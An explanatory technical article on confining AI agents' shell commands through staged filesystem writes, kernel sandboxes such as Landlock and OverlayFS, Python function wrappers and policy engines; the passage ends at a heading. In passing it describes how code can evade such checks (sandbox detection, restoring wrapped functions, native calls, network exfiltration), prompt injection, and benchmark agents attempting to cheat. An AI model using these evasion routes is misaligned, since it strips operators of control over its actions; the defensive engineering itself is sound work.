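# Sandboxing agent shell commands with temporary filesystem overlays and write checks at exit

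## Why stage an agent's writes instead of trusting or refusing the command?

Staging is a way to run a command whose effects on files nobody can predict with confidence. The sandbox runs the command but saves every file change in a temporary location, leaving the real files unchanged. When the command ends, a person or a program reviews the changes and either applies them to the real files (a commit) or deletes them (a discard).

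The technique has found a new use with AI agents. An agent is a language model running inside a program that carries out the actions the model requests, and many agents have a shell tool. A shell, the program behind a terminal window, reads a line of text and starts the programs it names. The model writes such a line, the surrounding program passes it to a shell, and the model receives the command's output and a number indicating success or failure, which it can use in the next step. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, describe executable code as the native action space of these agents, in contrast to a menu of predefined functions. A designer can check what each function on a menu might break, but this is much harder with a shell because it gives access to nearly every program on the machine.

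A process is a running program. For most commands, the shell starts another process, which may start more. Here, a subprocess means a separate program that the agent's tool starts, together with every program that one starts in turn. To open or delete a file, an ordinary process must ask the operating system's kernel through a system call, which the kernel grants or refuses. A common reason for refusal is the file's permissions, which record which users may read, write or run it. But an agent on a developer's machine usually runs under the developer's own account, so the permissions that keep other users out of the developer's files do not keep the agent out. A policy adds narrower rules about what one command or session may read, change or contact.

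### A clean-up script that deletes the wrong directories

Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, introduce `try`, a Linux command that stages the writes of whatever command follows it. One of their examples shows how far a command's effects can stray from its text. A developer asks a language model for a script that cleans up the directory the script sits in, and the model produces a file, `delete.sh`, containing this line:

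```
rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*
```

`rm -fr` deletes files and directories, with everything below them, without asking. What it deletes depends on the rest of the line, which the shell evaluates first. `$0` is the name used to call the script. `${0%/*}` is that name without its last slash and anything after it, which leaves the directory if the name is a full path. `cd` moves into this directory, and `&&` runs the next command only if `cd` succeeded. `echo $PWD` prints the current directory, and `$( )` inserts that output into the argument of `rm`. The final `/*` stands for every entry in that directory.

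Suppose the script is in `/home/ana/old`. If Ana runs `sh /home/ana/old/delete.sh`, `rm` receives the entries of `/home/ana/old`, as she intended. If she first moves into the directory and runs `sh delete.sh`, `$0` is just `delete.sh`, which contains no slash, so the shell cuts nothing off. `cd delete.sh` fails because `delete.sh` is a file. The `&&` then skips `echo`, so the substitution is empty and the shell puts nothing in front of `/*`. The argument covers every top-level directory on the machine, and `rm` deletes everything in them that Ana has permission to write.

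The scenario is an illustration, but *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, traces the same expression in the updater for Valve's Steam, which deleted entire filesystems in 2015. The updater stored the expression's result in a variable, and the `rm` that used the variable came some 340 lines later.

This is hard to catch from the command's text alone. Ana's two calls run the same file and differ only in the name they use for it. An agent making the second call would submit `sh delete.sh`, which does not contain the word `rm`. To foresee the outcome, a reviewer would have to open the script, know the current directory and carry out the shell's substitutions in the right order. The developer can avoid this work by running `try sh delete.sh`, which lists the directories marked as deleted, starting with `/home`, and asks whether to apply the changes.

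### What analysis can find before the command runs

Software can do a good part of the reviewer's work. SaSh, built by Lazarek and colleagues, uses symbolic execution, which steps through a script without running it and uses placeholders for the values it cannot know. At the `cd` in Steam's script, SaSh splits the analysis into one branch where `cd` succeeds and the variable holds a directory, and another where `cd` fails and the variable is empty. It follows both branches to the `rm`, looks up a short specification of what `rm` does to its arguments, and uses a constraint solver to check whether either branch can delete a critical path such as `/`. SaSh takes 4.8 seconds on the full 450-line script to report that the branch with the empty variable can do so, and it gives no such warning on the repaired version.

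On 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs, SaSh found 115 and raised no false alarms on the repaired versions. ShellCheck, the usual checker for shell scripts, gave a relevant warning for 42. Lazarek and colleagues drew up the classes of bug SaSh looks for by reviewing these same scripts, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it works on unfamiliar ones. Stronger evidence comes from the 70 previously unknown bugs it found in 44 open-source projects, whose maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing.

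SaSh has gaps that matter more to an agent's operator than to the maintainer of a script. Experts wrote its command specifications by hand for a small library of commands, and SaSh treats any other command as if it had no effects. That presumably includes a Python program the model has just written. SaSh follows `eval`, which runs text as a command, only where it can determine the whole text in advance, and it does not track file contents.

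The one bug it missed was in a Debian installation script. When a user calls the script with an option to list packages, it prints the list and then deletes the target directory the user named. Deleting such a directory is often correct, but it was wrong here because the user only wanted a list. Analyzing the script cannot reveal what the user wanted.

### Three moments for a decision

A policy can reach its verdict before the command runs, at each operation the command attempts, or after the command has ended.

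Refusing a command before it runs leaves nothing to undo, but the policy has to judge a prediction of what the command will do. The crudest prediction relies on the command's name. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) present a Linux agent sandbox that can inspect each program's arguments as the program starts, but they warn against treating a name match as a barrier, since hostile code can rename or reimplement a forbidden tool. Some commands offer a better prediction through a dry-run mode that reports what they would do. However, `find` has no such mode, although it can delete every file it matches. A dry run can also be incomplete. Lamprou and colleagues found that the dry run of `rsync`, a file-copying tool, leaves effects out of its log file that `try` captures by running the command for real.

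In-line enforcement allows or denies each operation when the program attempts it. Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel, works this way. Salaün (2025), in *Landlock*, describes it as a way for any process, including one without administrator rights, to restrict itself. According to CS50's manual page *Landlock*, a Landlock policy is a set of access rights, such as opening a file read-only or making a directory, tied to a file hierarchy. The Linux kernel documentation explains that every new thread inherits its parent's restrictions, so they also apply to the process's future children. A sandbox can therefore restrict a process just before the process starts the agent's command, and every program that the command launches will run under the same rules.

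The resulting guarantee is short. Let P be the command's first process and W the set of paths that the policy opens for writing. Then, for every kind of write that Landlock's access rights cover,

writes(P and all its descendants) ⊆ W.

In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), an experiment in training a small language model, Landlock blocks access to forbidden paths however the command is worded, even if it reaches them through a second shell, an interpreter or a compiled helper program. If the kernel's version of Landlock is too old, the sandbox doesn't run the command, because the command would be unconfined.

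If `delete.sh` had run under such a policy, with Ana's project directory as W, the kernel would have protected her photographs and mail. But it would have let `rm` empty the project, because an agent that edits the project needs permission to write there. *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) describes the same gap on shared scientific computers, where a malicious user could destroy earlier results inside a directory that the policy opens for writing. It proposes a fresh directory for each job, which works for batch computations. A coding agent has to change existing files, so a fresh directory helps only if someone copies the project in and the results back out, which is already close to staging.

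Deciding one operation at a time has other problems. A rule about paths cannot distinguish the fortieth deletion in a proper clean-up from the fortieth in a disastrous one. Lamprou and colleagues object that bubblewrap, a Linux sandboxing tool, can leave a program in an inconsistent state by blocking an effect during execution, as when an installer has replaced half of its files and cannot write the rest. Wang and Zheng point out that someone must fix a static policy before the agent has decided what to run. In their example, `npm install`, which downloads JavaScript packages, needs network access and permission to write to the package directory, but the tests that follow should have neither.

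An exit check compares the staged writes with the policy after the command has ended. The sandbox runs the command in a temporary write context, a period during which all writes are diverted, often using an overlay, a view of the filesystem that shows a writable layer on top of the unchanged files. The command sees its own changes as if they were real and runs to the end, so the check can compare all the actual paths with the policy together. Lamprou and colleagues report that users of `try` often discarded a run because it had changed more than they expected. One such command was `chmod +x *`, which marks files as executable and had affected every file in the directory. The number of changes revealed the mistake, since any one of them would have looked harmless.

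The policy check happens only after the command has run. Staging files does not hold back messages that the command sends over the network, so these have already gone out by the time of the check. The command also has to do its full work before the policy can reject it. On five commands with their own dry-run mode, that mode took 0.03 seconds on average, while running the command under `try` and discarding the result took 0.26 seconds.

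A sandbox can use more than one of these moments. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock makes each decision at the earliest point where it can be made soundly. Landlock enforces fixed limits on paths. When a decision depends on a value known only during the run, such as the destination of a network connection, a supervising process examines the system call. Sandlock denies any operation that neither mechanism can safely evaluate. It can also capture writes within the permitted workspace and commit or discard them at exit. The exit check therefore handles changes that are in a permitted location but can be judged only from the finished result.

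A Landlock rule on a layer of an overlay does not restrict the combined view that the command sees, because the kernel treats the layers and the combined view as separate file hierarchies.

### Accidents and attacks

A threat model is a statement of the dangers a design must withstand. Two threat models recur among these sandboxes. In the first, a well-meaning agent makes a mistake, as in the `rm` example. Lamprou and colleagues design `try` for everyday mistakes and accidents, and they explicitly exclude malicious programs that know about `try` and attempt to bypass it.

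Wang and Zheng assume the second case, in which the confined process may run code that an attacker has influenced or read data that an attacker controls, including package scripts, downloaded files and generated commands. They trust the kernel, Sandlock's supervisor and the program that runs the agent, and they leave kernel flaws out of scope. An operator still faces this case with a well-behaved model. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page, the model follows them as if they were legitimate, and the agent issues the attacker's commands.

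Staging writes catches accidental damage more reliably than deliberate attacks. `delete.sh` deletes the same directories inside an overlay as outside it, so the exit check shows the damage. Hostile code can evade the check by looking for signs of a sandbox and doing no harm until it finds none, or by sending a stolen key over the network without changing any files.

Ahead-of-time analysis also assumes that the caller is acting in good faith. A malicious caller could invoke Steam's updater so that the expression expands to `/home`, but Lazarek and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases because a tool that considered them would have to warn about the vast majority of `rm` commands in practical use. Sandlock's protection also varies in strength with the threat. It limits memory by counting what a process requests through certain system calls, which Wang and Zheng consider sufficient for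 trusted code with bugs. They consider cgroups, the kernel's own resource controls, stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

The two models are not always clearly separate. Lamprou and colleagues also recommend `try` for risky third-party packages, citing `node-ipc`, a JavaScript library whose earlier versions modified critical system files. They tested `try` on five code repositories with an injected attack meant to copy the system's list of user accounts into a README file, and `try` prevented it by hiding the list from the command. Nothing suggests that attacks like these were written with `try` in mind, so the tests support using it against accidents and unprepared attackers but don't show how well it would work against someone who had studied it.

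## How far does wrapping a language's standard library go?

The simplest place to stage writes is inside the tool runtime, the program that carries out the agent's requests, because this requires no operating system support. Many tool runtimes are written in Python, where tools change files mostly through a few standard functions: `open` to create or edit a file, `os.remove` to delete one, `os.rename` to move one, and `subprocess.run` to start another program. The runtime can replace these functions with its own.

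Python makes it easy to swap one library function for another. The `os` module is in effect a table that maps names to functions, and Python looks up `remove` in that table each time a program calls `os.remove(path)`. After the assignment `os.remove = staged_remove`, later calls to `os.remove` run `staged_remove`, with no change to the calling code. The new function could log the call or refuse it. For staging, it carries out the call on a different path and returns as the original would have.

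### A temporary write context in Python

A Python context manager runs code at the start and end of a `with` block, so it suits a temporary write context. The one below covers edits and deletions in a single project directory. The caller supplies `policy`, a function that takes the set of written files and the set of deleted files and returns true to approve the changes.

```python
import builtins, io, os, shutil, subprocess, tempfile
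from contextlib import contextmanager
from pathlib import Path

@contextmanager
def staged_writes(project, policy):
    project, deleted = Path(project).resolve(), set()

    def relative(path):              # raises an error outside the project
        return Path(path).resolve().relative_to(project)

    def current(rel):                # where the newest version of a file is
        staged = stage / rel
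        return staged if staged.exists() or rel in deleted else project / rel

    def staged_open(file, mode="r", *args, **kwargs):
        rel = relative(file)
        if set(mode) & set("wax+"):  # this call may write
            source, copy = current(rel), stage / rel
            copy.parent.mkdir(parents=True, exist_ok=True)
            if source != copy and source.exists():
                copy.write_bytes(source.read_bytes())
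            return io.open(copy, mode, *args, **kwargs)
        return io.open(current(rel), mode, *args, **kwargs)

    def staged_remove(path):
        rel = relative(path)
        if not current(rel).exists():
            raise FileNotFoundError(path)
        (stage / rel).unlink(missing_ok=True)
        if (project / rel).exists():
            deleted.add(rel)

    def refuse(*args, **kwargs):
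        raise PermissionError("no subprocesses in this context")

    originals = builtins.open, os.remove, subprocess.run
    with tempfile.TemporaryDirectory() as tmp:
        stage = Path(tmp)
        builtins.open, os.remove, subprocess.run = staged_open, staged_remove, refuse
        try:
            yield                    # the body of the with block runs here
        finally:
            builtins.open, os.remove, subprocess.run = originals
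        written = {f.relative_to(stage) for f in stage.rglob("*") if f.is_file()}
        removed = deleted - written
        if not policy(written, removed):
            raise PermissionError("policy rejected the changes")
        for rel in written:
            shutil.copyfile(stage / rel, project / rel)
        for rel in removed:
            os.remove(project / rel)
```

The code before `yield` runs on entry, creating the staging directory and swapping the functions, and the code after it runs on exit. If the body of the `with` block stops with an error, the context restores the original functions and deletes the staging directory without applying the staged changes.

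Suppose Ana's project, `/home/ana/site`, contains an old log file and `config.json`, which sets a port number to 8000. An agent's tool runs this:

```python
with staged_writes("/home/ana/site", policy):
    with open("/home/ana/site/config.json", "w") as f:
        f.write('{"port": 9000}')
    os.remove("/home/ana/site/old.log")
```

The call to `open` reaches `staged_open`. The mode `"w"` is for writing, so the function copies `config.json` into the staging directory and opens the copy. The tool writes the new port number, 9000, to the copy, and the real file still has 8000. If the tool then opens `config.json` to read it, `current` finds the staged copy first and the tool gets 9000.

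The call to `os.remove` reaches `staged_remove`, which leaves `old.log` where it is and adds its name to the set `deleted`. The set is needed because the staging directory also lacks the project's untouched files, so a file's absence there doesn't show that it was deleted. If the tool tries to open `old.log` again, `current` points to a path in the staging directory where no file exists, and the tool gets the usual "file not found" error.

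On exit, the context lists one written file and one deletion. Ana's policy might allow any edit but only deletions of `.log` files. Both changes pass, so the context copies the new `config.json` over the old one and deletes the real `old.log`. If the tool had also deleted `index.html`, the policy would have rejected the whole set and all three files would have stayed unchanged.

The example handles only ordinary files in existing directories, and a usable version needs much more. A staged `os.rename` has to write the file under its new name and mark the old name as deleted. The runtime also has to replace functions that only read, such as `os.listdir` and `os.path.exists`, because they would still report `old.log` after a staged deletion. Some functions have two names. For instance, `io.open` is the same function as `open`, and Python's `pathlib` module uses it. The example calls `io.open`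 to reach the real function from inside its replacement for `open`, but a tool that writes through `pathlib` would bypass staging for the same reason.

The replacement also affects the whole process. If the runtime keeps its own log outside the project and another thread opens it during the `with` block, that thread gets an error. But writes to a file that the program opened before the block still go immediately to the real file.

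### The subprocess gap

`subprocess.run` is the hard case because it starts another program, and the replaced `open` exists only in the memory of the agent's Python process. When that process starts `sed`, a text-editing program, the kernel gives `sed` its own memory and loads its code from disk. `sed` contains no Python and opens files through its own system calls to the kernel. If the child is a Python program, the wrapper doesn't reach it either, because the child loads a fresh copy of the standard library with the original functions.

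Suppose the context let subprocesses through. After staging port 9000, the tool moves to the project directory and runs `sed -i s/8000/9500/ config.json`, which replaces 8000 with 9500 in the file. `sed` reads the real file, which still contains 8000 because the first edit is only staged, and writes 9500 into the project. The list at exit contains only the edit that went through `open`. If the policy approves that edit, the commit overwrites 9500 with 9000, and the second edit is lost. If the policy rejects it, the project keeps the 9500 even though it should not have changed.

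The wrapper must therefore refuse to start the child, as `refuse` does above, or start it inside a layer that the operating system provides. Refusal is reasonable for an agent that only edits documents. But a coding agent's compilers, test runners and version control are usually separate programs, and its shell tool is little use without them. The standard library has several other functions that start programs, and each needs the same treatment.

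Starting the child process inside a layer can take only a small change to the tool. In an example from *Building a Custom Sandbox*, a page from Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source toolkit for building agents, the shell tool's function passes the command to a helper program. The helper runs it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, and returns the output and exit code. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each proposed command in a temporary overlay and traces its system calls, so it doesn't matter what language the program is written in.

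If the wrapper and the layer both stage writes, they have to share the staged files. For example, an agent might use Python to change the port in `config.json` from 8000 to 9000 and then run the tests. If the tests run in a child process with a separate layer, they would still read 8000. The runtime can solve this by running its own file tools in the same layer as the child process. The layer then stages writes for both, so the Python functions no longer need to redirect anything.

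### Why replaced functions cannot hold hostile code

A wrapper restricts only code that keeps calling its replacement functions. `staged_open` sits in the same memory as the code it restricts, and Python has no protected area within a process where a wrapper could keep its functions out of reach. The original functions also stay in memory because the wrapper needs them, so any code in the process can restore them by changing the tables of names, as the wrapper did.

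Many Python packages include native code, compiled from C or Rust, that can make system calls without looking up a Python name in those tables. A program can therefore bypass the wrappers unintentionally. For example, Python's `sqlite3` module keeps a database in an ordinary file, which the underlying C library opens and writes directly. A tool that saved a record inside the `with` block would change the real database, and the exit check would not list the change.

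Since version 3.8, Python has also had audit hooks, which are functions that a program registers to observe such operations. The interpreter passes them a named event before certain operations, including opening a file, deleting one and starting a subprocess, and a hook can stop the operation by raising an error. The events come from inside the interpreter, so `io.open` triggers the same event as `open`. A hook could enforce a policy as each operation happens, but it could not stage writes, because it cannot redirect them to another path.

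Python's documentation for `sys.addaudithook` says that audit hooks are for collecting information and are unsuitable for implementing a sandbox, because malicious code can trivially disable or bypass a hook added from Python. If security depends on a hook, the program that embeds Python should at least add it through the C interface before the interpreter starts, and remove or closely monitor any module that allows arbitrary changes to memory, according to the documentation. A hook is therefore useful for detecting when a non-malicious tool opens a file that the wrapper missed.

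TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale from 0 to 4 for the strength of agent sandboxes. A barrier scores 1 if the confined process can ignore or bypass it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it and nobody can lift it once it applies. Landlock scores 3, while the context manager above would score 1 against hostile code.

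### A runtime that brings its own shell and Python

A designer can also close the subprocess gap by not starting ordinary programs. If the runtime contains its own shell, in which `rm` is a built-in function rather than a separate program, the runtime carries out every deletion itself and can check each one.

Strands Box, a sandbox that AWS released as open source in October 2026, takes this approach for much of what an agent does. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), it confines the agent with Seatbelt, the macOS kernel sandbox, and sends its actions through four checkpoints: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker for servers that offer extra tools over the Model Context Protocol (a common interface between agents and tools), and a gateway for network traffic. A policy engine evaluates each action before the checkpoint carries it out and denies any action that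 no rule permits. Seatbelt is there to keep the agent from bypassing the checkpoints.

The rules are in Dogwood, a policy language that AWS had released in August. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) compares it with Cedar, an earlier policy language from Amazon that judges one request at a time. A Dogwood rule can also refer to what the agent has already done. If a₁, a₂, … are the agent's actions in order, then

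Cedar: decision on aₙ = f(aₙ)

Dogwood: decision on aₙ = f(aₙ; a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ and their outcomes).

The four checkpoints write to one shared history, so a rule can connect actions that went through different tools. In one of Help Net Security's examples, a rule blocks outbound web requests once the agent has opened anything in a directory of customer data, whether through the shell or through Python. Another rule allows `git push` only after the tests have passed. A third limits an agent to three Slack posts in ten minutes. A fourth post gets an error that names the rule, so the agent can tell that it should wait.

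The engine enforces its rules in line and keeps a history of earlier actions, but each action takes effect as soon as it is approved. A similar cap on deletions might stop an agent at the sixth file, but the first five would already be gone. The context manager would have staged all six deletions and could have discarded them together. Sistla and colleagues raise a different objection: such histories attach no lasting labels to the files themselves.

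An operator can also make the history incomplete by accident. If the operator's configuration file grants the agent direct access to some files, the operating system limits that access, but reads and writes to those files never reach the policy engine. If the customer-data directory is among them, the agent can read a customer's record without the read being added to the history, so it won't trigger the rule about web requests. To put a file under a rule, the operator has to leave it off the direct-access list, so that the agent can reach it only through the interpreters.

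### What the supplied interpreter gives up

The main drawback is limited compatibility. The strictest version is Strands Shell, a separate tool from the same project. Its package page, *A virtual shell for AI agents*, says the shell makes no system calls and cannot start another process. It works on an in-memory filesystem, which is empty until the operator grants files to it. The page recommends granting source code in a copy mode, so that the agent changes copies instead of the live files. This is also a form of staging, but without a kernel layer. The shell can run only the commands its developers have written into it, so if a task needs a compiler or a project's own test program, the agent has to run it somewhere else.

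With Trusted Remote Execution (Rex), another AWS release, the agent also has to give up its usual language. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* explains that scripts are written in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the system, and can reach the machine only through operations that Rex provides. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) reports that Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy before making the system call. This is practical for reading logs and restarting services, which are among the jobs AWS designed Rex for, but an agent repairing an existing Python project cannot run that project in Rhai.

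Strands Box is less strict. Rules about tests and `git push` suggest that it can also start real programs. Once a compiler or test runner runs as an ordinary process, its file operations presumably no longer pass through the interpreter, and only Seatbelt's limits apply to them. That would reopen the subprocess gap for the programs a coding agent needs most. Box's Python interpreter probably also has limits, because packages with compiled parts usually depend on internal details of the standard interpreter.

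Full compatibility took Snowflake, a data-platform company, a lot of work. Its customers run Python code with arbitrary packages on its servers, and its first sandbox allowed only a fixed list of system calls. Snowflake's *Rebuilding Snowpark's Execution Sandbox with gVisor* (2026) reports that popular packages kept needing calls missing from the list, some of them too dangerous to add. Snowflake moved to gVisor, a Google program that intercepts system calls and reimplements most of the Linux kernel's interface outside the kernel. Even then, some memory-heavy Python jobs created over 500 times as many memory regions as before and crashed, and a bug in loading programs crashed real packages. A supplied interpreter avoids this work because it leaves out most of the software that requires it.

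An interpreter also adds code that the operator has to trust. In the company's post on the design of Strands Box, Amazon engineer Marc Brooker acknowledges that Box has more such code than the alternatives and that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS wrote the code in Rust and tested it with fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs. Box was released as a developer preview for Macs with Apple chips, so it has had little use that might expose such bugs.

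### Letting the operating system set the boundary

A library wrapper is more useful inside an operating-system sandbox than as a substitute for one. The kernel can stop a process from reaching a file by any route, but it receives only system calls, while the wrapper has access to the library function the program called and its arguments.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) needed both. The benchmark tests whether an agent can repair or build a neural network by working on its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, rather than by running the network repeatedly to find the answer. Its Linux sandbox uses bubblewrap to deny writes outside the agent's working directory and restrict the agent's network access, and it blocks compilers and interpreters for other languages. But the kernel cannot distinguish running the neural network from analyzing its weights, because both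 are arithmetic. A simple cap on computation does not help either, since some permitted analyses take more computation than running the network once.

A guard loads into the agent's Python processes and wraps the network's weights in a modified version of the arrays in NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical work. When the agent multiplies an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix, the guard adds 2mkn operations to the process's total. It also tracks where each array came from to detect when a series of steps amounts to running the network. The guard is a Python wrapper and can't monitor programs written in other languages, so the sandbox blocks them.

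Marasini and colleagues tested the combination with 29 scripted attempts to cheat and 30 honest scripts, running each three times. Their audit flagged 28 of the cheats every time, the sandbox blocked the other one, and no honest run raised a false alarm. But they wrote both the cheats and the defenses, and a script does not adapt when blocked. In the benchmark itself, the audit quarantined 39 of 312 runs by real models. Nobody had reviewed those runs when the results came out, so the false alarm rate on real agents is unknown.

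But the sandbox does not protect everything inside it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports a case in which a library's input check failed and the credentials inside the surrounding virtual machine could be stolen, even though the virtual machine itself was not breached.

For staged files, the same pairing runs the whole tool runtime inside a layer that captures every write, including those from subprocesses and native code, and keeps the Python wrapper for detail. The layer's list might show that `a.txt` has disappeared and `b.txt` is new, while the wrapper's log can show that the agent renamed one to the other, and in which tool call. The wrapper can also reject a forbidden write immediately with an error that names the rule, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a long command to finish to find out. When the two records disagree,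 the exit check should use the layer's list. A change that appears there but not in the wrapper's log may come from a subprocess or a database library, and the exit check has to apply the policy without the wrapper's detail.

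## How does a temporary overlay capture everything a subprocess writes?

Programs as different as `sed`, a compiler and a database library all have to ask the kernel to open a file before writing to it. The kernel looks up the file's path using a table of mounts, which records the filesystem that supplies each part of the directory tree. If a sandbox adds an overlay to this table, every program that opens a path under the overlay gets the overlay's version of the file. On Linux the usual choice is OverlayFS, which has been part of the kernel since 2014.

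### How OverlayFS combines directories

Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, the kernel's own documentation of the feature, describes a mount that uses four directories:

- The lower directory holds the existing files, which OverlayFS never changes.
- The upper directory receives all the changes. It is empty at the start.
- The work directory is scratch space for the kernel, for instance to prepare a file before moving it into the upper directory. It must be empty and on the same filesystem as the upper directory.
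- The merged directory is where the combined view appears, and it is the one that programs use.

For Ana's project, the command to create the overlay could be:

```
mount -t overlay overlay \
  -o lowerdir=/home/ana/site,upperdir=/tmp/s/upper,workdir=/tmp/s/work \
  /tmp/s/merged
```

When a program opens a file in the merged directory, the kernel looks in the upper directory first and then in the lower one. An overlay can have several lower directories, in a fixed order. If L₀ is the upper directory and L₁, …, Lₙ are the lower ones, then for a file at path p

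view(p) = the entry for p in Lₖ, where k is the smallest i such that Lᵢ has an entry for p.

Directories work differently, because a directory in the upper layer usually contains only a few changed files. If both layers have a directory with the same name, the kernel merges their lists of entries and shows each name once. The directory's own permissions and other metadata come from the upper layer.

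### A read, an edit, a creation and a deletion

Suppose the project contains `config.json`, `index.html` and `old.log`, and an agent runs this script in the merged directory:

```
grep port config.json
echo '<p>Open on Sundays</p>' >> index.html
echo 'Sundays 10-16' > hours.txt
rm old.log
```

`grep` opens `config.json` for reading. The upper directory has no such file, so the kernel opens the one in the lower directory. The upper directory stays empty.

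The second line opens `index.html` to append to it, which requires write access. Before the open succeeds, the kernel copies the file into the upper directory, an operation called copy-up. The kernel first creates any parent directories missing from the upper directory. It then creates a file with the same owner, permissions and modification time, and copies the contents. Finally, it copies the extended attributes, which are small named pieces of metadata attached to a file. The shell adds its line to this copy, and any program that opens `index.html` afterwards gets the copy.

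`hours.txt` is new, so the kernel simply creates it in the upper directory.

`rm` is harder because the kernel must hide `old.log` without changing the lower directory. It creates a whiteout, a marker with the same name in the upper directory. The whiteout is usually a character device with the otherwise unused device number 0/0. Character devices are files that normally represent hardware such as a terminal. When a program looks for `old.log`, the kernel finds the whiteout first and reports that the file does not exist. It also omits the whiteout from directory listings.

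Seen from outside the overlay, the upper directory now looks like this:

```
/tmp/s/upper/
    hours.txt     the new file
    index.html    a full copy of the page, with the extra line
    old.log       a whiteout (character device 0/0)
```

The real project still contains `old.log` and the original `index.html`, and it has no `hours.txt`.

Deleting a directory also leaves a single whiteout, however many files the directory held. But a command may then create a new directory with the same name, as build tools often do. Suppose the project also has a `build` directory with fifty old files, and the agent runs `rm -r build`, `mkdir build` and a compiler that writes `build/app.js`. The new `build` replaces the whiteout. If the kernel merged it with the lower `build`, the fifty deleted files would come back. The kernel therefore marks the new directory as opaque by setting the extended attribute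 `trusted.overlay.opaque` to `y`, and ignores any lower directory of the same name. Ordinary users cannot set `trusted.` attributes, so overlays they mount can use the prefix `user.` instead.

An exit check has to read these attributes. If it listed only the files in the upper directory, it would report one new file, `build/app.js`, and miss fifty deletions.

### What the upper directory leaves out or adds

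The upper directory records the final state of what the command changed, not each operation it performed. Reads leave no trace. Neither does a temporary file that the command creates and then deletes, because the lower directory has no copy to hide.

The upper directory can contain identical copies of files that the subprocess never changed. Copy-up happens when a program opens a file for writing, and some programs open a file for both reading and writing but only read it. The check has to compare the contents of each copy with the original to avoid reporting these files as edits.

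Copy-up also copies the whole file, even if the command only changes the file's permissions or appends one line to a log of several gigabytes. The `metacopy` option postpones copying the contents until a program opens the file for writing. Brown advises against using it with untrusted layers, because an attacker could prepare a file in one that gives access to a different file in the lower layer.

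OverlayFS handles a few operations differently from an ordinary filesystem. By default, it refuses to rename a directory that exists in the lower layer and returns the same error as for a move between two disks. `mv` responds by copying the directory and deleting the original, but a program without that fallback fails. Hard links, which are multiple names for one file, can also break. If a command edits the file under one name, only that name gets the new copy, and the others still show the old contents. OverlayFS has options to correct both behaviors.

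The lower directory must not change while the overlay is mounted. If it does, the overlay's behavior is undefined, according to Brown, although it will not crash or deadlock. This rule is awkward on a developer's machine because the developer may well save a file while an agent's command is running. The command might then get the old version or the new one, and the documentation doesn't specify which.

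### Mounting without administrator rights

The `mount` command above has two problems. Ana needs administrator rights to run it, and the overlay appears at `/tmp/s/merged`, so a script that writes to `/home/ana/site/index.html` by its full path would change the real file. `try` solves both with namespaces, a feature of the Linux kernel that gives a group of processes its own version of some part of the system. It uses three kinds:

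- A user namespace has its own user IDs. `try` maps Ana's ID to 0, the ID of the administrator account, root. Processes inside appear to run as root and may create mounts there, but the kernel still gives them only Ana's access to real files.
- A mount namespace has its own table of mounts. An overlay that `try` adds to it is invisible to the rest of the machine, and disappears when the namespace does.
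- A process (PID) namespace has its own process numbers. Processes inside can see and signal only one another.

OverlayFS has its own protection against misuse of the apparent root rights. Brown explains that the kernel checks each access twice, once against the credentials of the requesting process and once against those of whoever created the mount. Ana therefore cannot use her overlay to open a file that she could not open without it.

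This lets Ana run `try` as an ordinary user. The alternative would be to install it as a setuid program, which runs with root's rights no matter who starts it, so any bug in it could endanger the whole machine. Lamprou and colleagues say that most modern Linux distributions let ordinary users create user namespaces by default, and that container tools such as Podman also depend on this. Some administrators disable this permission because it gives ordinary users access to parts of the kernel that only root could otherwise reach, and `try` cannot work on their machines.

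### One overlay for each top-level directory

`try` first creates a temporary directory for the run, or uses one that the caller has named. The simplest design would then be a single overlay with `/`, the root of the whole filesystem, as its lower directory. But the upper directory has to be somewhere under `/` as well, and OverlayFS does not allow the upper and lower directories to overlap. `try` therefore creates a separate overlay for each top-level directory, such as `/home`, `/etc` and `/usr`, each with its own upper and work directory. It mounts the merged views side by side in a directory that will become the command's root:

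```
sandbox/
    upperdir/    home/  etc/  usr/  ...    captured changes
    workdir/     home/  etc/  usr/  ...    the kernel's scratch space
    tmproot/     home/  etc/  usr/  ...    what the command will use as /
```

Nested mounts complicate this. Suppose the directory `/home/ana/data` on Ana's main disk contains a forgotten file, and an administrator has mounted a second disk there. While the second disk is mounted, nobody can reach the forgotten file through that path. An overlay with `/home` as its lower directory would ignore the second disk and show the forgotten file. It would thus hide data that the command needs, and might expose data that the administrator had covered up on purpose. The kernel stops an ordinary user from mounting such an overlay, and also stops processes in the new namespace from unmounting the second disk.

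In that case, `try` calls mergerfs, a separate program that presents a directory and everything mounted below it as one filesystem. `try` then uses this view as the lower directory. mergerfs runs outside the kernel, which usually slows file operations. The project's introductory page, *Do, or do not. There is no try*, lists mergerfs or the similar program unionfs as a requirement on machines with nested mounts. If neither is installed, `try` prints a warning, and the command may be unable to enter the directory.

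OverlayFS also cannot keep its upper directory on another OverlayFS, which is the filesystem that Docker commonly gives each container, the isolated environment in which it runs programs. If `try` detects that it is running on OverlayFS, it mounts a `tmpfs`, a filesystem held in memory, over its temporary directory. Large staged builds are therefore likely to use a lot of memory when agents run in containers. Brown notes that NFS, a type of network filesystem, is also unsuitable for the upper directory because it lacks features that OverlayFS needs there.

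### Devices, the new root and the command itself

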